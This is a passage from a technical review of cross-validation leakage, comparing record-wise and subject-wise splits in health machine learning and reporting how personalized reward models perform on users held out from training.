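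That correlation doesn't measure the dependence that matters here. For people with the same diagnosis in the simulation above, with b and c both equal to 1, two records from one person share that person's fingerprint, so across the population they correlate at b²/(b² + c²) = 0.5. Within one person's series of recordings, the fingerprint is constant, so the correlation is zero. Both values are correct, and which one is relevant depends on whether future records will come from the same people. Little's model assumes they will, which corresponds to testing a reward model on known users in the same period. A diagnostic tool has to work on new patients, so handling the mismatch between the people in training and the people in the test is part of its task.

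The point about underfitting is stronger. In the walking example, a classifier that gives each new person the diagnosis of the nearest known walker gets all four people wrong because there are too few people to learn from. The activity data shows the same weakness on a larger scale, where error fell from 27% to 7% as the training set included more people. But a tool trained on too few people will have this weakness in the clinic as well, so revealing it isn't a flaw in the test. The estimate is too pessimistic only if the final model learns from many more people than the tested ones did, which can happen when a developer tests with two folds and then trains the product on everybody.

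Little also raised practical concerns about splitting by subject. People differ so much that subject-wise estimates vary widely in small studies. Holding people out also doesn't remove other confounds, meaning incidental differences between the groups that a model can use as a shortcut. If all the healthy participants are younger than the patients, a classifier can detect age instead of disease and still score well on a subject-wise test, and readers may trust the result because it used the approved split. He suggested running both kinds of split, treating an unexpected difference between the results as a sign of a confound, and then fixing the confound.

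### The replies

Varoquaux agreed that changing the split can measure a confound but can't remove it, and that some ways of controlling for confounds leave a model with less to learn from. But he still wanted the intended use to decide the split. He pointed out that when the same patient with a chronic disease comes in twice, anyone would be tempted to diagnose by recognizing the patient. By the same rule, he said, a method meant for other hospitals must be shown to work on sites that were not in training.

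Varoquaux described a different remedy for confounds such as age. Older people move more in brain scanners, and movement affects the images, so a model that predicts age from brain scans might be detecting movement. He and his colleagues checked for this by testing on a subset of people chosen so that age and movement were uncorrelated. He also advised against leaving out one case at a time, because such small test sets measure error poorly, and preferred to hold out 10% to 20% of the data and repeat the split many times.

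Saeb and colleagues answered that record-wise testing on a small group would make even nose length appear to diagnose Parkinson's disease, because it can identify people already in the training data. They conceded that subject-wise scores can also be too high, since developers who keep checking results on the same test subjects will adjust their design to suit them. Those subjects should therefore be set aside from the start. They also rejected record-wise splitting for prognosis, because a model might then use Wednesday's diagnosis to judge a patient's condition on Tuesday. They expected a start-up that relied on record-wise results to diagnose new patients to fail.

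### Shuffling the diagnoses

Neither side had shown directly what a classifier learns under a record-wise split. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, worked out a way to do so. Their method scores classifiers by ROC-AUC, or AUC for short, which is 0.5 for guessing. It has five steps:

1. Divide the records at random into a training set and a test set.
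2. Shuffle the diagnoses among the people, so that each person gets one made-up diagnosis for all their records.
3. Train a new classifier on the training records with the made-up diagnoses.
4. Measure its AUC on the test records, counting the made-up diagnoses as correct.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 thousands of times.

Shuffling removes any systematic link between the recordings and the disease. But each patient has the same shuffled label in the training and test sets, so a classifier that recognizes the person can still predict that label. The median AUC across all the shuffles will be about 0.5 if the classifier isn't recognizing anyone, and well above 0.5 if it is. In the second case, the median shows how high the classifier can score by recognition alone.

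If the AUC with the real diagnoses is higher than nearly all the AUCs with shuffled diagnoses, the classifier has also learned something about the disease. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an AUC at least as high as the real one.

A separate test checks whether the median is higher than expected by chance. It shuffles the recordings among all the people, which destroys the fingerprints, and recomputes the median. Chaibub Neto and colleagues did this 1,000 times with 300 shuffles of the diagnoses each time, which meant training 300,000 classifiers. They also offer a shortcut, which compares the median with the distribution of AUC under random guessing. Without ties, that distribution is roughly normal with mean 0.5 and variance (n + 1)/(12·n₁·n₀), where n is the number of test records, n₁ of them from patients and n₀ from healthy people. With 550 test records from each group, the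 standard deviation is 0.017, so a median of 0.6 would be almost six standard deviations above chance. A median close to 0.5 is less conclusive, because the full test can detect weak fingerprints that the shortcut misses.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues applied the method to data from mPower, a study that collected voice recordings and finger-tapping tests through an iPhone app. They used data from 11 men with Parkinson's and 11 without, matched by age, who had each supplied at least 100 records. On the voice recordings, a record-wise test gave an AUC of 0.952 with the real diagnoses and a median of 0.954 with shuffled ones. The classifier had learned to recognize the men but showed no sign of having learned which of them had Parkinson's. On the tapping data, it also recognized individuals, but the AUC with the real diagnoses was higher than in all but 1.4% of the shuffles, so it had learned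 something about the disease too.

The same team's published version, *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (2019), adds two public sets of Parkinson's voice recordings, one from Little's own research. In both, the shuffled AUCs were again centered far above 0.5. Other researchers have used the method on other conditions. In *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* (2021), classifiers trained on record-wise splits of movement data identified individual children with 100% accuracy, and shuffling the diagnoses confirmed that the classifiers relied on identity.

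These results rule out underfitting as the whole explanation of the gap between the two splits. The shuffling test never holds anyone out, so a model's weakness on new people can't explain the AUC of 0.954. Chaibub Neto and colleagues also simulated Little's own model, in which every person has a different average, the records are otherwise independent, and the disease has no effect. The record-wise AUC was still 0.89. That number may accurately forecast performance on further recordings from the same 20 simulated people, but those people don't need a classifier to diagnose them, because their diagnoses are already in its training data.

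Little's objections were partly right, though. On the tapping data, subject-wise results varied a lot between splits with 22 people and became much clearer with 290, and the researchers accept that underfitting was part of the reason. The shuffling test also provides the direct evidence of a confound that he asked for. But a raised shuffled median doesn't prove that a classifier has failed to learn the disease. In one simulation, people differed only in the disease, and the median still rose to 0.55, because a shuffle can by chance give most of the real patients the same made-up diagnosis. The test also doesn't measure how accurate a classifier will be on new people, which still requires a subject-wise split. Later work such as *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) starts from that split and addresses other questions.

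### More people, more classifiers

Recognition can still inflate scores when a study is large. In the mPower voice data, record-wise AUC fell as the number of people grew from 22 to 240, but the shuffled AUCs stayed high. *Impact of the Choice of Cross-Validation Techniques* (Tougui, Jilbab and El Mhamdi, 2021) used two mPower recordings per person, 4,926 in all, from about 2,460 people. A support vector machine, a standard kind of classifier, scored about 73.5% in record-wise cross-validation and between 62% and 63% in subject-wise cross-validation. So one other recording of the same person was enough to inflate the score by about 11 points.

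Tougui and colleagues had also set aside a third of the people beforehand. Tested on them, the support vector machine's accuracy was not far above guessing. The record-wise estimate had been about 20 points too high and the subject-wise estimate about 10 points too high. For a random forest, the subject-wise estimate was off by about 3 points, and the record-wise estimate by more than 25. It isn't clear why the subject-wise estimate was so far off for the support vector machine. One possible cause is tuning the classifier on the same people later used to test it, the kind of reuse Saeb and colleagues had warned about.

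The type of classifier makes a large difference. *Participant-Aware Model Validation for Repeated-Measures Data* (Karbalaie, Abtahi and Häger, 2026) studied 72 people who had had knee ligament surgery. Cameras and force plates recorded each person hopping sideways on one leg 5 to 10 times, for a total of 623 trials. Ten classifiers predicted from one trial whether the person was afraid of another injury, according to a single questionnaire answer. The table gives the accuracy of six of them.

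| Classifier | Random 10-fold split | One participant held out at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Extra trees | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| k-nearest neighbors | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Extreme Gradient Boosting | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Random forest | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Logistic regression | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.70 | 0.63 |

The k-nearest neighbors method labels a trial using the most similar trials in training, and after a random split many of those will be other hops by the same person. Logistic regression weighs the ten features the same way for everyone, so it can't easily identify individuals, and its score drops by only 6 points. (The paper's text gives the drop for the two linear methods as no more than 3 points, which doesn't match its table.) Sharma's experiments with duplicated records showed a similar contrast between flexible and simple models. A developer who chose by the random split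 would prefer extra trees to logistic regression because it scores 21 points higher, but its lead is only 2 points when the test participants are new.

Even the figures in the right-hand column may be too high. Before splitting the data, Karbalaie and colleagues ranked 624 candidate features once on data pooled across participants, and used the ranking to pick the ten features. They argue that fixing the features in advance prevents bias, but if the ranking used the fear labels of people who later served as test participants, those people were not entirely new to the model.

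Testing on held-out people doesn't always lower the score much. *Non-Contact Detection of Apnea-like Breathing Cessations Using Laser Speckle Pattern Analysis* (2026) describes a system that detects pauses in breathing with a laser. Its accuracy was 84.9% when the researchers split by subject and 87.0% when they spread everyone's recordings over the folds. Accuracy varied more between folds in the subject split, with a standard deviation of 11.6 points compared with 3.0. In one fold of three people, accuracy fell to 66.7% because of one person with unusual signals. Little had predicted this kind of spread and counted it against subject-wise testing, but developers need to know about it because some future users will be unusual too.

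### When the label changes within a person

In most of these studies, each person has a single label. Someone has Parkinson's disease in every recording or in none, so a model can predict the label just by recognizing the person. Preference labels can change from one record to the next. A model that recognizes Ana can't predict which answer she chose unless it has also learned what she likes and can tell which answer has more of it. The shuffling test doesn't transfer directly to preference data, because it needs one label per person. Chaibub Neto and colleagues point out this requirement and mention activity recognition as a case where the test doesn't apply as it stands. They suggest that a restricted form of shuffling might work there, but leave it to future research.

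Activity recognition is therefore a closer parallel to preference prediction than diagnosis is. In *A Quantitative Comparison of Overlapping and Non-Overlapping Sliding Windows*, Dehghani and colleagues (2019) explain that one person's records resemble each other even when the activities differ, because people have their own ways of moving and because records made close together in time are alike. *How Validation Methodology Influences Human Activity Recognition Mobile Systems* (2022) reports that Dehghani's team found random splits raised scores by about 10%, and by 16% when neighboring records overlapped in time.

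Testing on data recorded close in time to the training data can inflate a score, even when the model has trained on the same people. *MoCap-Referenced Neck–Shoulder sEMG–IMU Decoding for Discrete Assistive Commands* (2026) reports on a system that reads commands from muscle signals and movement in the neck and shoulders, tested on people who were also in training. Accuracy was 96.9% when the researchers randomly divided overlapping slices of each trial between training and test, and 92.1% when they kept each trial whole. Because the people were the same in both cases, the 4.8-point difference doesn't come from knowing a person's habits. The equivalent for a reward model is a random split that puts turns from one conversation in both training and test.

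The gap between splitting by record and splitting by subject can be large even when the label varies within a subject. For example, one patient can have both normal and abnormal heartbeats. *DeepArrhythmia* (2026) compares the two ways of splitting a standard set of heart recordings. When the training and test sets contained different patients, a neural network detected 9.7% of the abnormal beats that start above the heart's lower chambers. When the beats were split at random, it detected 90.0%. For fusion beats, in which a normal and an abnormal beat merge, it detected 0.5% with the split by patient and 87.5% with the random split. If a rare type of beat comes mainly from a few patients, a model may need those patients in its training data to learn it at all, so part of this gap may come from the underfitting that Little described.

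Other labels vary around a personal norm. Blood pressure changes during the day, but a model that identifies the person can predict their usual level and be roughly right. *Estimating blood pressure from the electrocardiogram* (2025), a large study with negative results, found that record-wise validation inflated performance in this way. Preferences can also vary around a personal norm, as they do for the users in the worked example who chose their favored length in 80% of pairs.

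*Predictive models for health-related quality of life built on two telemonitoring datasets* (Tashkovska, Krsteski and colleagues, 2024) is probably the health study closest to a test of a personalized assistant. People with heart failure wore sensors and reported each day how they felt. The label is subjective and changes from day to day. One version has three classes (worse than usual, the same or better), and the other leaves out "the same". The researchers tried all three kinds of split and measured performance by F1, averaged so that rare answers count as much as common ones.

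| Dataset and classes | Random split | Later half of known patients' data | New patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| HeartMan, three classes | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| HeartMan, two classes | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Chiron, three classes | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Chiron, two classes | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Scores drop only slightly when models are tested on later days instead of random days, and some of that drop comes from training on half of each patient's data instead of nine tenths. When tested on new patients, a model loses nearly all of its advantage over a constant answer. In the Chiron data, 67% of the three-class reports said "the same". The trained model scored 0.28 on new patients, while a model that always answered "the same" would score 0.27. The researchers conclude that an app would have to ask each patient for some reports at the start. Those reports would be its adaptation records.

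The scores for later days are probably somewhat too high, because many of the features compare a day's measurement with the patient's average over the whole study, including days after the one being predicted. The features for new patients used the same kind of average, though, so the model had plenty of unlabelled history from them and still could not predict how they felt.

The three columns differ in which records they test as well as in what the model knows about the patient. *Take it Personally* (2026), a study of inferring emotions from pulse signals, avoids this confound by testing three models on the same days. It splits each participant's data by whole days and tests on the later ones. The first model trains only on other people, the second on other people plus the participant's early days, and the third on the early days alone. The difference in performance between the first two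 models therefore measures what the participant's own data adds.

Even activity recognition is an imperfect parallel to reward modeling, because its labels mean the same thing for everyone. People climb stairs in different ways, but the correct label is the same, so a model trained on enough people can usually identify a new person's activity. But two people may choose differently between the same two answers, so a reward model could lose much more than 5 points on new users who have supplied no records, even if it was trained on data from thousands of people.

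## What happens to annotator and reward models when users are held out

How much worse a model performs on new users depends mostly on whether those users supply any records first. The clearest evidence about users who supply none comes from models that predict ratings, which are closely related to reward models. Researchers have mostly tested reward models on new users who supply between four and fifty records.

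### Predicting how one person will rate a text

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model can learn how a particular person will rate a text. They combined five datasets in which annotators judged the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails, the safety of chatbot conversations and the sentiment of tweets. Together these contain 147,297 ratings of 21,632 texts by 2,614 US annotators. The model was Llama 3 8B with an output layer like a reward model's, except that it chose among three or five rating levels instead of giving a single score.

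They trained the model on four kinds of input: the text alone, the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education, the text with an ID number for the annotator, and the text with all of these. They split the data either by text, so that the test texts were new but every test annotator had also rated texts in the training data, or by annotator, so that the test annotators were new. They ran each combination of input and split with 30 random seeds and measured macro-F1. The paper shows the scores only in charts, but the pattern was similar in all five tasks.

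| Added to the text | Effect for known annotators | Effect for new annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, race and education | Small, consistent improvement | Negligible |
| ID number | Much larger improvement | Negligible |
| Both | About the same as the ID number alone | Negligible |

The ID number was bound to fail for new annotators, because a number that never appeared in training gives the model no information about the person, and the model received none of their ratings. This is a test with k = 0, so it can't show whether a few ratings from each new annotator would have helped.

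It is more surprising that demographics didn't help with new annotators. The model is given their age and gender just as it is for known annotators, so if it had learned that older people find certain emails ruder, that should have helped with new people too. A shortage of data probably doesn't explain this, because the two splits have almost the same number of training ratings (42,519 and 42,413 for sentiment). The split by annotator leaves fewer people to learn from, but there were still 1,036 for sentiment.

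Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that the model was using demographics to recognize individuals. In the intimacy data, for example, 16 annotators are college-educated white women aged 18 to 24, but only one is a college-educated multiracial man aged 40 to 44, so his demographics are enough to identify him. To check this, they returned to the split by text and compared annotators whose combination of attributes was unique in the test set with annotators who had the most common combinations. Demographics helped most with the unique annotators and gave no consistent or substantial improvement for the others.

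The paper also mentions that people with rare profiles may have had experiences that affect their ratings more strongly. The comparison can't fully rule this out, since nobody else in the data has the same profile. But recognition explains both results, as well as why adding demographics to an ID number didn't help.

According to Orlikowski and colleagues, Deng and colleagues (2023) also found that learned annotator vectors did not help on unseen annotators, but Fleisig and colleagues (2023) found that demographics improved predictions while annotator IDs made them worse than predictions from the text alone. How much annotator information helps may therefore depend on the dataset and on how the model receives that information.

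In the split by annotator, most of the test texts, including all 350 safety conversations, were also in the training data with other people's ratings attached. The model given only the text could therefore learn how other people had rated the texts it was tested on. This makes it unwise to compare raw scores between the two splits, though one can still compare how much the user information adds within each.

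The result about unique annotators matters for developers who personalize with written profiles. Four demographic attributes were enough to single out many people, and a profile that also includes someone's values and stated preferences will single out nearly everyone. If a reward model is more accurate on known users when given such profiles, it may only be using them to identify each user.

### Reward models and real people who supply a few records

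Papers on personalized reward models usually report a "seen" accuracy for known users and an "unseen" accuracy for new users who have supplied k records. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) defines both this way and adds that a user with no records can be given the average of all the known users.

Three of the models with published results of this kind, including LoRe from Bose and colleagues, give each person weights on shared scoring functions. Another, Meta Reward Modeling from Cai and colleagues, trains the starting weights so that a single adjustment step works well for a new person. The third, VRF from *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, uses an encoder to estimate a person's taste and the uncertainty of that estimate, and derives the weights from both.

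The next table covers real people only. The baseline is a model without user information, trained on the pooled records of the known users. In cells with two figures, the first is for known users and the second for new users. Accuracies are in percent and gains are in percentage points.

| Model and data | Known + new users | Records per known user | k | Baseline | Personalized model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
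| LoRe, PRISM | 643 + 643 | about 4 | about 4 | 64.0 / 61.0 | 71.0 / 71.0 | 7.0 / 10.0 |
| LoRe, Reddit TL;DR | 20 + 20 | 100 | 50 | 60.0 / 60.0 | 65.0 / 66.2 | 5.0 / 6.2 |
| LoRe, Reddit TL;DR | 20 + 20 | 150 | 50 | 63.2 / 64.3 | 66.2 / 66.7 | 3.0 / 2.4 |
| Meta Reward Modeling, PRISM | 1,287 in two halves | half of their data | half of their data | 64.3 / 64.2 | 64.8 / 64.9 | 0.5 / 0.7 |
| Meta Reward Modeling, Reddit TL;DR | 20 + 20 | 100 | 50 | 67.8 / 67.8 | 68.7 / 69.0 | 0.9 / 1.2 |
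| Meta Reward Modeling, Reddit TL;DR | 20 + 20 | 150 | 50 | 68.1 / 68.2 | 69.0 / 69.5 | 0.9 / 1.3 |
| VRF, PRISM | 623 + 623 | about 9 | about 10 | 60.0 / 60.2 | 62.1 / 61.6 | 2.1 / 1.4 |
| VRF, Reddit TL;DR | 20 + 20 | 150 | 50 | 61.5 / 60.4 | 63.3 / 62.4 | 1.8 / 2.0 |

LoRe's gain on PRISM grows when the users are new. The other gains hold, changing by at most 1.2 points, about as much as the accuracies vary between repeated runs. One reason these results look so different from the rating study's is that the new users here had supplied records. On PRISM, they had supplied about as many as the known users had, so by the reasoning in the worked example, accuracy should be similar for both groups. Another reason is that most of these gains are small, and a gain of half a point can't shrink by much.

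The table leaves out Cai and colleagues' best version of Meta Reward Modeling because it starts from a newer pretrained reward model than the baseline apparently does. The newer model scored 0.6 to 1.0 points higher than the older one even without any training on PRISM. The table instead uses the version that matches the baseline, which reduces the gain for known users from 1.0 point to 0.5.

LoRe's gain over the baseline was larger on new users because the baseline's accuracy dropped from 64.0% on known users to 61.0% on new ones, while LoRe was equally accurate on both groups. About half of the baseline's drop probably comes from a difference in the test records, since Bose and colleagues also tested a pretrained reward model that they hadn't trained on either group, and its accuracy dropped from 58.8% to 57.3%. The rest could be because the baseline recognized known users from their prompts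 and couldn't do so with new ones. In the other two papers, the baseline did just as well on new users of PRISM as on known ones.

The same papers also include tests of each other's methods, so the results for LoRe and PAL on PRISM can be compared. PAL represents a person as a mixture of typical users and scores an answer by its distance from that person's ideal.

| Paper that introduced | Baseline | LoRe | PAL |
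|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 64.0 / 61.0 | 71.0 / 71.0 | 70.8 / 59.0 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.3 / 64.2 | 63.0 / 63.1 | 61.7 / 61.4 |
| VRF | 60.0 / 60.2 | 60.4 / 59.7 | 60.8 / 60.8 |

LoRe's accuracy on new users ranges from 59.7% to 71.0% across three papers. Some variation is expected because the VRF experiments used a small general language model as their base and made pairs from the highest- and lowest-rated answers to each prompt. But Cai and colleagues started from the same family of pretrained reward models as Bose and colleagues and used nearly the same number of people, so the 8-point difference between their results for LoRe is hard to explain. In all three papers, the paper's new method scored highest, and at least one older personalized method did no better than the baseline for new users.

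These disagreements are larger than nearly all the differences between known and new users. Telling a developer that personalization adds 10 points for new users would be rash, because a second team found that the same method subtracted one point. A gain of 0.5 to 2 points on PRISM is better supported because two papers found gains of that size, though each used its own method and neither independently replicated the other.

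### Simulated users whose tastes are already in the training data

Tests with simulated users can include far more users. The LoRe and VRF papers both use PersonalLLM. *CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tests a fourth model on 10,000 users who each care about one quality of an answer. In one version, half care about helpfulness and half about honesty. Another version adds one group that cares about following instructions and another that cares about truthfulness.

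| Model and data | Known + new users | Records per known user | k | Baseline | Personalized model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe, PersonalLLM, very diverse | 1,000 + 1,000 | 45 | 9 | 86.3 / 86.4 | 94.3 / 93.3 | 8.0 / 6.9 |
| LoRe, PersonalLLM, nearly uniform | 1,000 + 1,000 | 45 | 9 | 93.2 / 93.1 | 96.0 / 96.1 | 2.8 / 3.0 |
| VRF, PersonalLLM, very diverse | 1,000 + 1,000 | 45 | 9 | 90.3 / 90.5 | 95.6 / 95.1 | 5.3 / 4.6 |
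| VRF, PersonalLLM, nearly uniform | 1,000 + 1,000 | 45 | 9 | 94.8 / 94.6 | 96.8 / 96.4 | 2.0 / 1.8 |
| CoPL, two groups | 10,000 + 100 | 8 | 8 | 61.82 / 62.82 | 63.81 / 63.92 | 1.99 / 1.10 |
| CoPL, four groups | 10,000 + 100 | 16 | 16 | 56.15 / 55.65 | 62.57 / 61.62 | 6.42 / 5.97 |

With very diverse users, LoRe's gain is 1.1 points smaller for new users than for known ones, and VRF's is 0.7 points smaller. Neither gain shrinks when users are nearly uniform. With the smaller of its two base models, CoPL's gain shrinks by 0.9 points for two groups and by half a point for four. With the larger model, the gain for two groups was about 1.9 points for both known and new users. Each run tested only 100 new users on 50 pairs each, so the drop with the smaller model could easily be chance.

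Like the simulated users in *PAFO*, these held-out users have the same tastes as users in the training data. The CoPL training data contains thousands of members of every group, and nearly all the very diverse PersonalLLM users have the preferences of one of the same ten reward models. These tests don't include people who want something that nobody in the training data wanted, as some real customers will.

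CoPL also depends on what the new user labels. It builds a graph that links each user to the answers they chose or rejected. To place a new user, it averages the vectors of known users who chose some of the same answers, giving more weight to those whose predicted choices match the new user's actual ones. In the version with four groups, this gave an accuracy of 61.6%, compared with 59.9% for an unweighted average of the same people. But CoPL requires the new user to judge answers that known users have already judged. A company could arrange this with a short questionnaire at sign-up, but not through ordinary conversations, because the assistant writes new answers for each person.

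### What an overall average hides

Papers often add an "overall" accuracy, the plain average of the figures for known and new users. This average can hide a loss in accuracy for new users. In the test by Bose and colleagues on PRISM, PAL was 6.8 points more accurate than the baseline for known users and 2.0 points less accurate for new ones, but its overall accuracy was 2.4 points higher (64.9% against 62.5%).

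The average also assumes that half of the records come from new users, because the researchers chose to hold out half of the people. If p is the share of records from known users, PAL's expected gain is

6.8p − 2.0(1 − p)

and this is positive only if p is above 0.23. A product that gets nine tenths of its records from newcomers should expect 60.2% with PAL and 61.3% with the baseline. The developer would be paying for personalization that makes predictions worse. (PAL showed no such gap in the other two papers, so this calculation is about one set of results and may not apply to PAL in general.)

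On simulated data, other methods similarly beat the baseline for known users but fell below it for new ones. In Bose and colleagues' test on moderately diverse PersonalLLM users, variational preference learning beat the baseline by 6.1 points for known users and lost by 3.1 for new ones, yet its overall accuracy was 1.5 points higher. In the VRF experiments, PReF, which also combines shared scoring functions, reached 94.4% on very diverse known users but only 81.1% on new ones, while the baseline scored about 90% on both. PReF had 45 records from each known user and nine from each new one, so its drop may come partly from having fewer records and not only from the users being new.

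Averages over people can also hide large differences in accuracy between them. Meta Reward Modeling averaged about 65% on PRISM, but Cai and colleagues report that its accuracy for the worst-served tenth of users was only 37.9%, whether those users were known or new. They conclude that some people are hard to model. This may be true, but the low figure isn't good evidence for it, because each person in PRISM has few test records and some people will score badly by chance. If everyone had nine test records, roughly the number in the VRF experiments, and the model had a 65% chance of getting each one right, the lowest-scoring tenth would average about 37% even though no user was harder to model than any other.

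### Gains follow disagreement

If everyone prefers the same answer, a model doesn't need information about the user. Dong and colleagues therefore measured how much the users in three datasets disagreed before comparing methods. They counted the answer pairs on which anyone disagreed, and those on which at least 30% of users differed from the majority. They also computed how often each user agreed with the majority.

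| Dataset | Users | Any disagreement | At least 30% differ from the majority | Majority matches the user's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | simulated | 100% | 98% | 51% to 59% |
| PersonalLLM | simulated | 87% | 16% | 33% to 93% |
| Reddit TL;DR | real | 49% | 27% | 81% to 87% |

Personalization helped most on P-SOUPS, where users disagree about nearly everything by design. On Reddit TL;DR, nearly all methods did about equally well, including the one without user information. Dong and colleagues explain this by "room for personalization", the gap between a non-personalized model's accuracy and the consistency of people's own choices. If a non-personalized model gets 80% right and people would repeat only 85% of their choices, no method can gain more than about 5 points. They didn't know how consistent the Reddit TL;DR labelers were, so the room for personalization in that dataset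 is unknown.

Three datasets are too few to establish a rule, particularly when the one with the least disagreement is also the only one with real people. But the PersonalLLM tests, which vary disagreement while holding the prompts and answers fixed, show the same pattern for new users. As users become more alike, LoRe's gain falls from 6.9 to 6.4 to 3.0 points, and VRF's falls from 4.6 to 3.7 to 1.8.

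Choi and colleagues measured accuracy separately on pairs where groups of users agree and pairs where they disagree. In their two-group version, the groups disagree on about half of the test pairs. The baseline was right on 74.5% of the pairs that both groups labelled the same way, but on only 49.9% of the disputed ones, which is no better than guessing. Variational preference learning was right on 50.3% of the disputed pairs, although its total accuracy of about 61% looks respectable. CoPL did about as well on the disputed pairs as a model that knew each user's group and had every label.

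Some evidence also comes from real people. Orlikowski and colleagues divided their texts into those with more and less disagreement among annotators, and compared the spread of predicted ratings with the spread of actual ones. Adding annotator ID numbers brought the two spreads closer together mainly for the texts with more disagreement. These were known annotators, though, so it isn't clear that the same would hold for new ones.

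A small gain on held-out users may therefore mean that the method failed to adapt to new people or that the test contained few pairs on which people disagree. The gain for known users helps distinguish these explanations. If that gain is also small, as it was for Meta Reward Modeling, the problem can't be that the users were new.

### How far 30 to 300 records go

A new user who provides several hundred records could in principle be served almost as well as a known one. Dong and colleagues tested this on PersonalLLM by giving each method 30, 100 or 300 pairs from a simulated new user. They couldn't include their best method for known users, because it learns a vector for each person during training and has no procedure for adding people afterwards. So the method that performs best on known users may be unusable for new ones.

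The comparison covered three ways to personalize a reward model for a new user. The first used the reward model of the known user with the most similar preferences. The second took the reward model trained on everybody's records and fine-tuned it briefly on the new user's pairs. The third, group preference optimization (GPO), had learned from many examples how to predict a person's later choices from a handful of earlier ones. GPO was much better than the other two. With 30 to 300 pairs, it came close to the accuracy of a separate model trained on about 100,000 of the person's own pairs. Using the most similar user's model was only slightly better than not personalizing.

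This last result seems to conflict with CoPL, which also relies on similar users and worked well with 8 to 16 records. The difference may come from how many users are available to match. Dong and colleagues had eight simulated users, all with different tastes, so the closest match could still be a poor one. In the CoPL data, every new user has thousands of others with nearly the same tastes. A company with millions of customers might do better than either experiment suggests, but real people don't fall into four neat groups.

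GPO's success may not carry over to real people either. When Cai and colleagues tested it on new users, it was as accurate as the baseline on PRISM and 0.2 to 0.4 points better on Reddit TL;DR, where each new user supplied 50 records. Neither dataset matched the conditions under which GPO had done well, because PRISM has far fewer than 30 records per person and the Reddit TL;DR labelers mostly agree with each other. Testing whether GPO can serve real people as well as simulated ones would require dozens of records from each of many real people who disagree.

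### What reward models remember about raters

A reward model given no user information can still learn about the people in its training data. To study this, Verhoeven and colleagues measured, for each preference pair, how much more probability such a model gives to the person's actual choice when the pair is in its training data than when it isn't. They call the difference counterfactual memorization.

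To estimate memorization, they trained the same small Llama model on 25 subsets of the data, with each pair in 20 subsets and missing from five. As in any user-disjoint split, they kept or removed all of a person's pairs together. They did this with PRISM and with the English part of Community Alignment, which has about 770 users and 137,000 pairs. They then fitted a second model to find which features of the pairs and the people were associated with high memorization.

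In Community Alignment, information about the user was the second most important group of features. Nearly all of its effect came from users with no education beyond secondary school, whose choices the models predicted much worse when their data was missing from training. These users didn't differ from the others in their English or in the topics they discussed, but almost all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment aimed at people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models had memorized a trait of these users through their prompts and preferences. In PRISM, information about the user mattered less, and the strongest feature was which language model had written each answer.

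This finding partly answers whether a baseline can exploit the identity of its raters. It can apparently detect which group of people a record comes from, though that is less than recognizing individuals. A user-disjoint split can therefore be too easy. If the held-out users come from the same recruitment rounds as the training users, the model will already have learned about their group. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend making the test data differ more from the training data, for instance by holding out whole groups of users or all the answers from certain language models.

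Their results also suggest that accuracy drops most for new users whose preferences break simple rules. On unseen pairs, the models relied on such rules, like preferring the longer answer or the one that complies with the request, and they had to memorize the exceptions. In PRISM, the pairs with the highest memorization were typically those where the person chose a very brief answer. So a model without user information may predict the choices of someone like Ana, who likes short answers, fairly well if her records are in its training data, but poorly if she is new.

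However, their measure combines two effects. When a pair is missing from the training data, so are all of that person's other pairs, so the model can't have memorized the pair or learned anything about the person. Verhoeven and colleagues acknowledge that the two effects could be confused, but they think the risk is small because memorization varies much more between one person's pairs than between people. To separate the effects, they would need a third condition in which the pair is missing but the person's other pairs remain, as in a random within-user split. The difference between that condition and leaving the person out entirely would show how much the model gains from learning about the person.

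### Estimating the inflation for reward models

None of these studies trains the same personalized reward model under both a random within-user split and a user-disjoint split without adaptation. Orlikowski and colleagues come closest, but their models predict ratings of single texts. How much a within-user split inflates reward model scores therefore has to be inferred.

One can roughly estimate the inflation by assuming that a personalized model does no better than the baseline for a new user with no records. The estimate is the personalized model's accuracy on known users minus the baseline's accuracy on new ones. For LoRe on PRISM, this is 71.0 − 61.0 = 10 points. For VRF it is 1.9 points, and for Meta Reward Modeling 0.6. On Reddit TL;DR the estimates range from 0.8 to 5 points, and they are higher with simulated users who disagree a lot, at 7.9 points for LoRe on PersonalLLM and 6.9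 for CoPL with four groups.

The assumption could be wrong in either direction, because a personalized model can do better or worse than the baseline even for people who supply no records. VRF's lead over its closest competitor on new PRISM users was largest, at 1.9 points, when each person had supplied only one record. Part of its advantage may therefore come from better shared scoring functions.

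These estimates also don't account for near-duplicates from the same conversation. Such near-duplicates can raise accuracy for new users as well as known ones if a new user's adaptation and test records come from one conversation. Similar scores for the two groups therefore can't rule out this kind of leakage.

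## Building a test for new users

In a test for new users, the model must have no information about the test users beyond their adaptation records. This can be difficult to ensure because many parts of a personalized model are trained on user data, and because a training user and a test user may have judged the same answers.

Suppose a company has 1,200 users with six conversations each and three labelled comparisons per conversation, for a total of 21,600 records. As in the earlier worked example, half the users prefer short answers and half prefer long ones, and each user chooses their preferred length in 80% of pairs.

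### Weak and strong generalization

Recommender researchers worked out most of this procedure more than twenty years ago. Marlin (2003), in *Modeling User Rating Profiles For Collaborative Filtering*, compared models that predict how people will rate films. To test weak generalization, he held out one rating from each user and trained on the rest. To test strong generalization, he trained on all the ratings from one group of users. He then gave the trained model all but one of the ratings from each person in a second group and had it predict the missing one. In the film-rating dataset EachMovie, the first group had 30,000 people and the second had 5,000.

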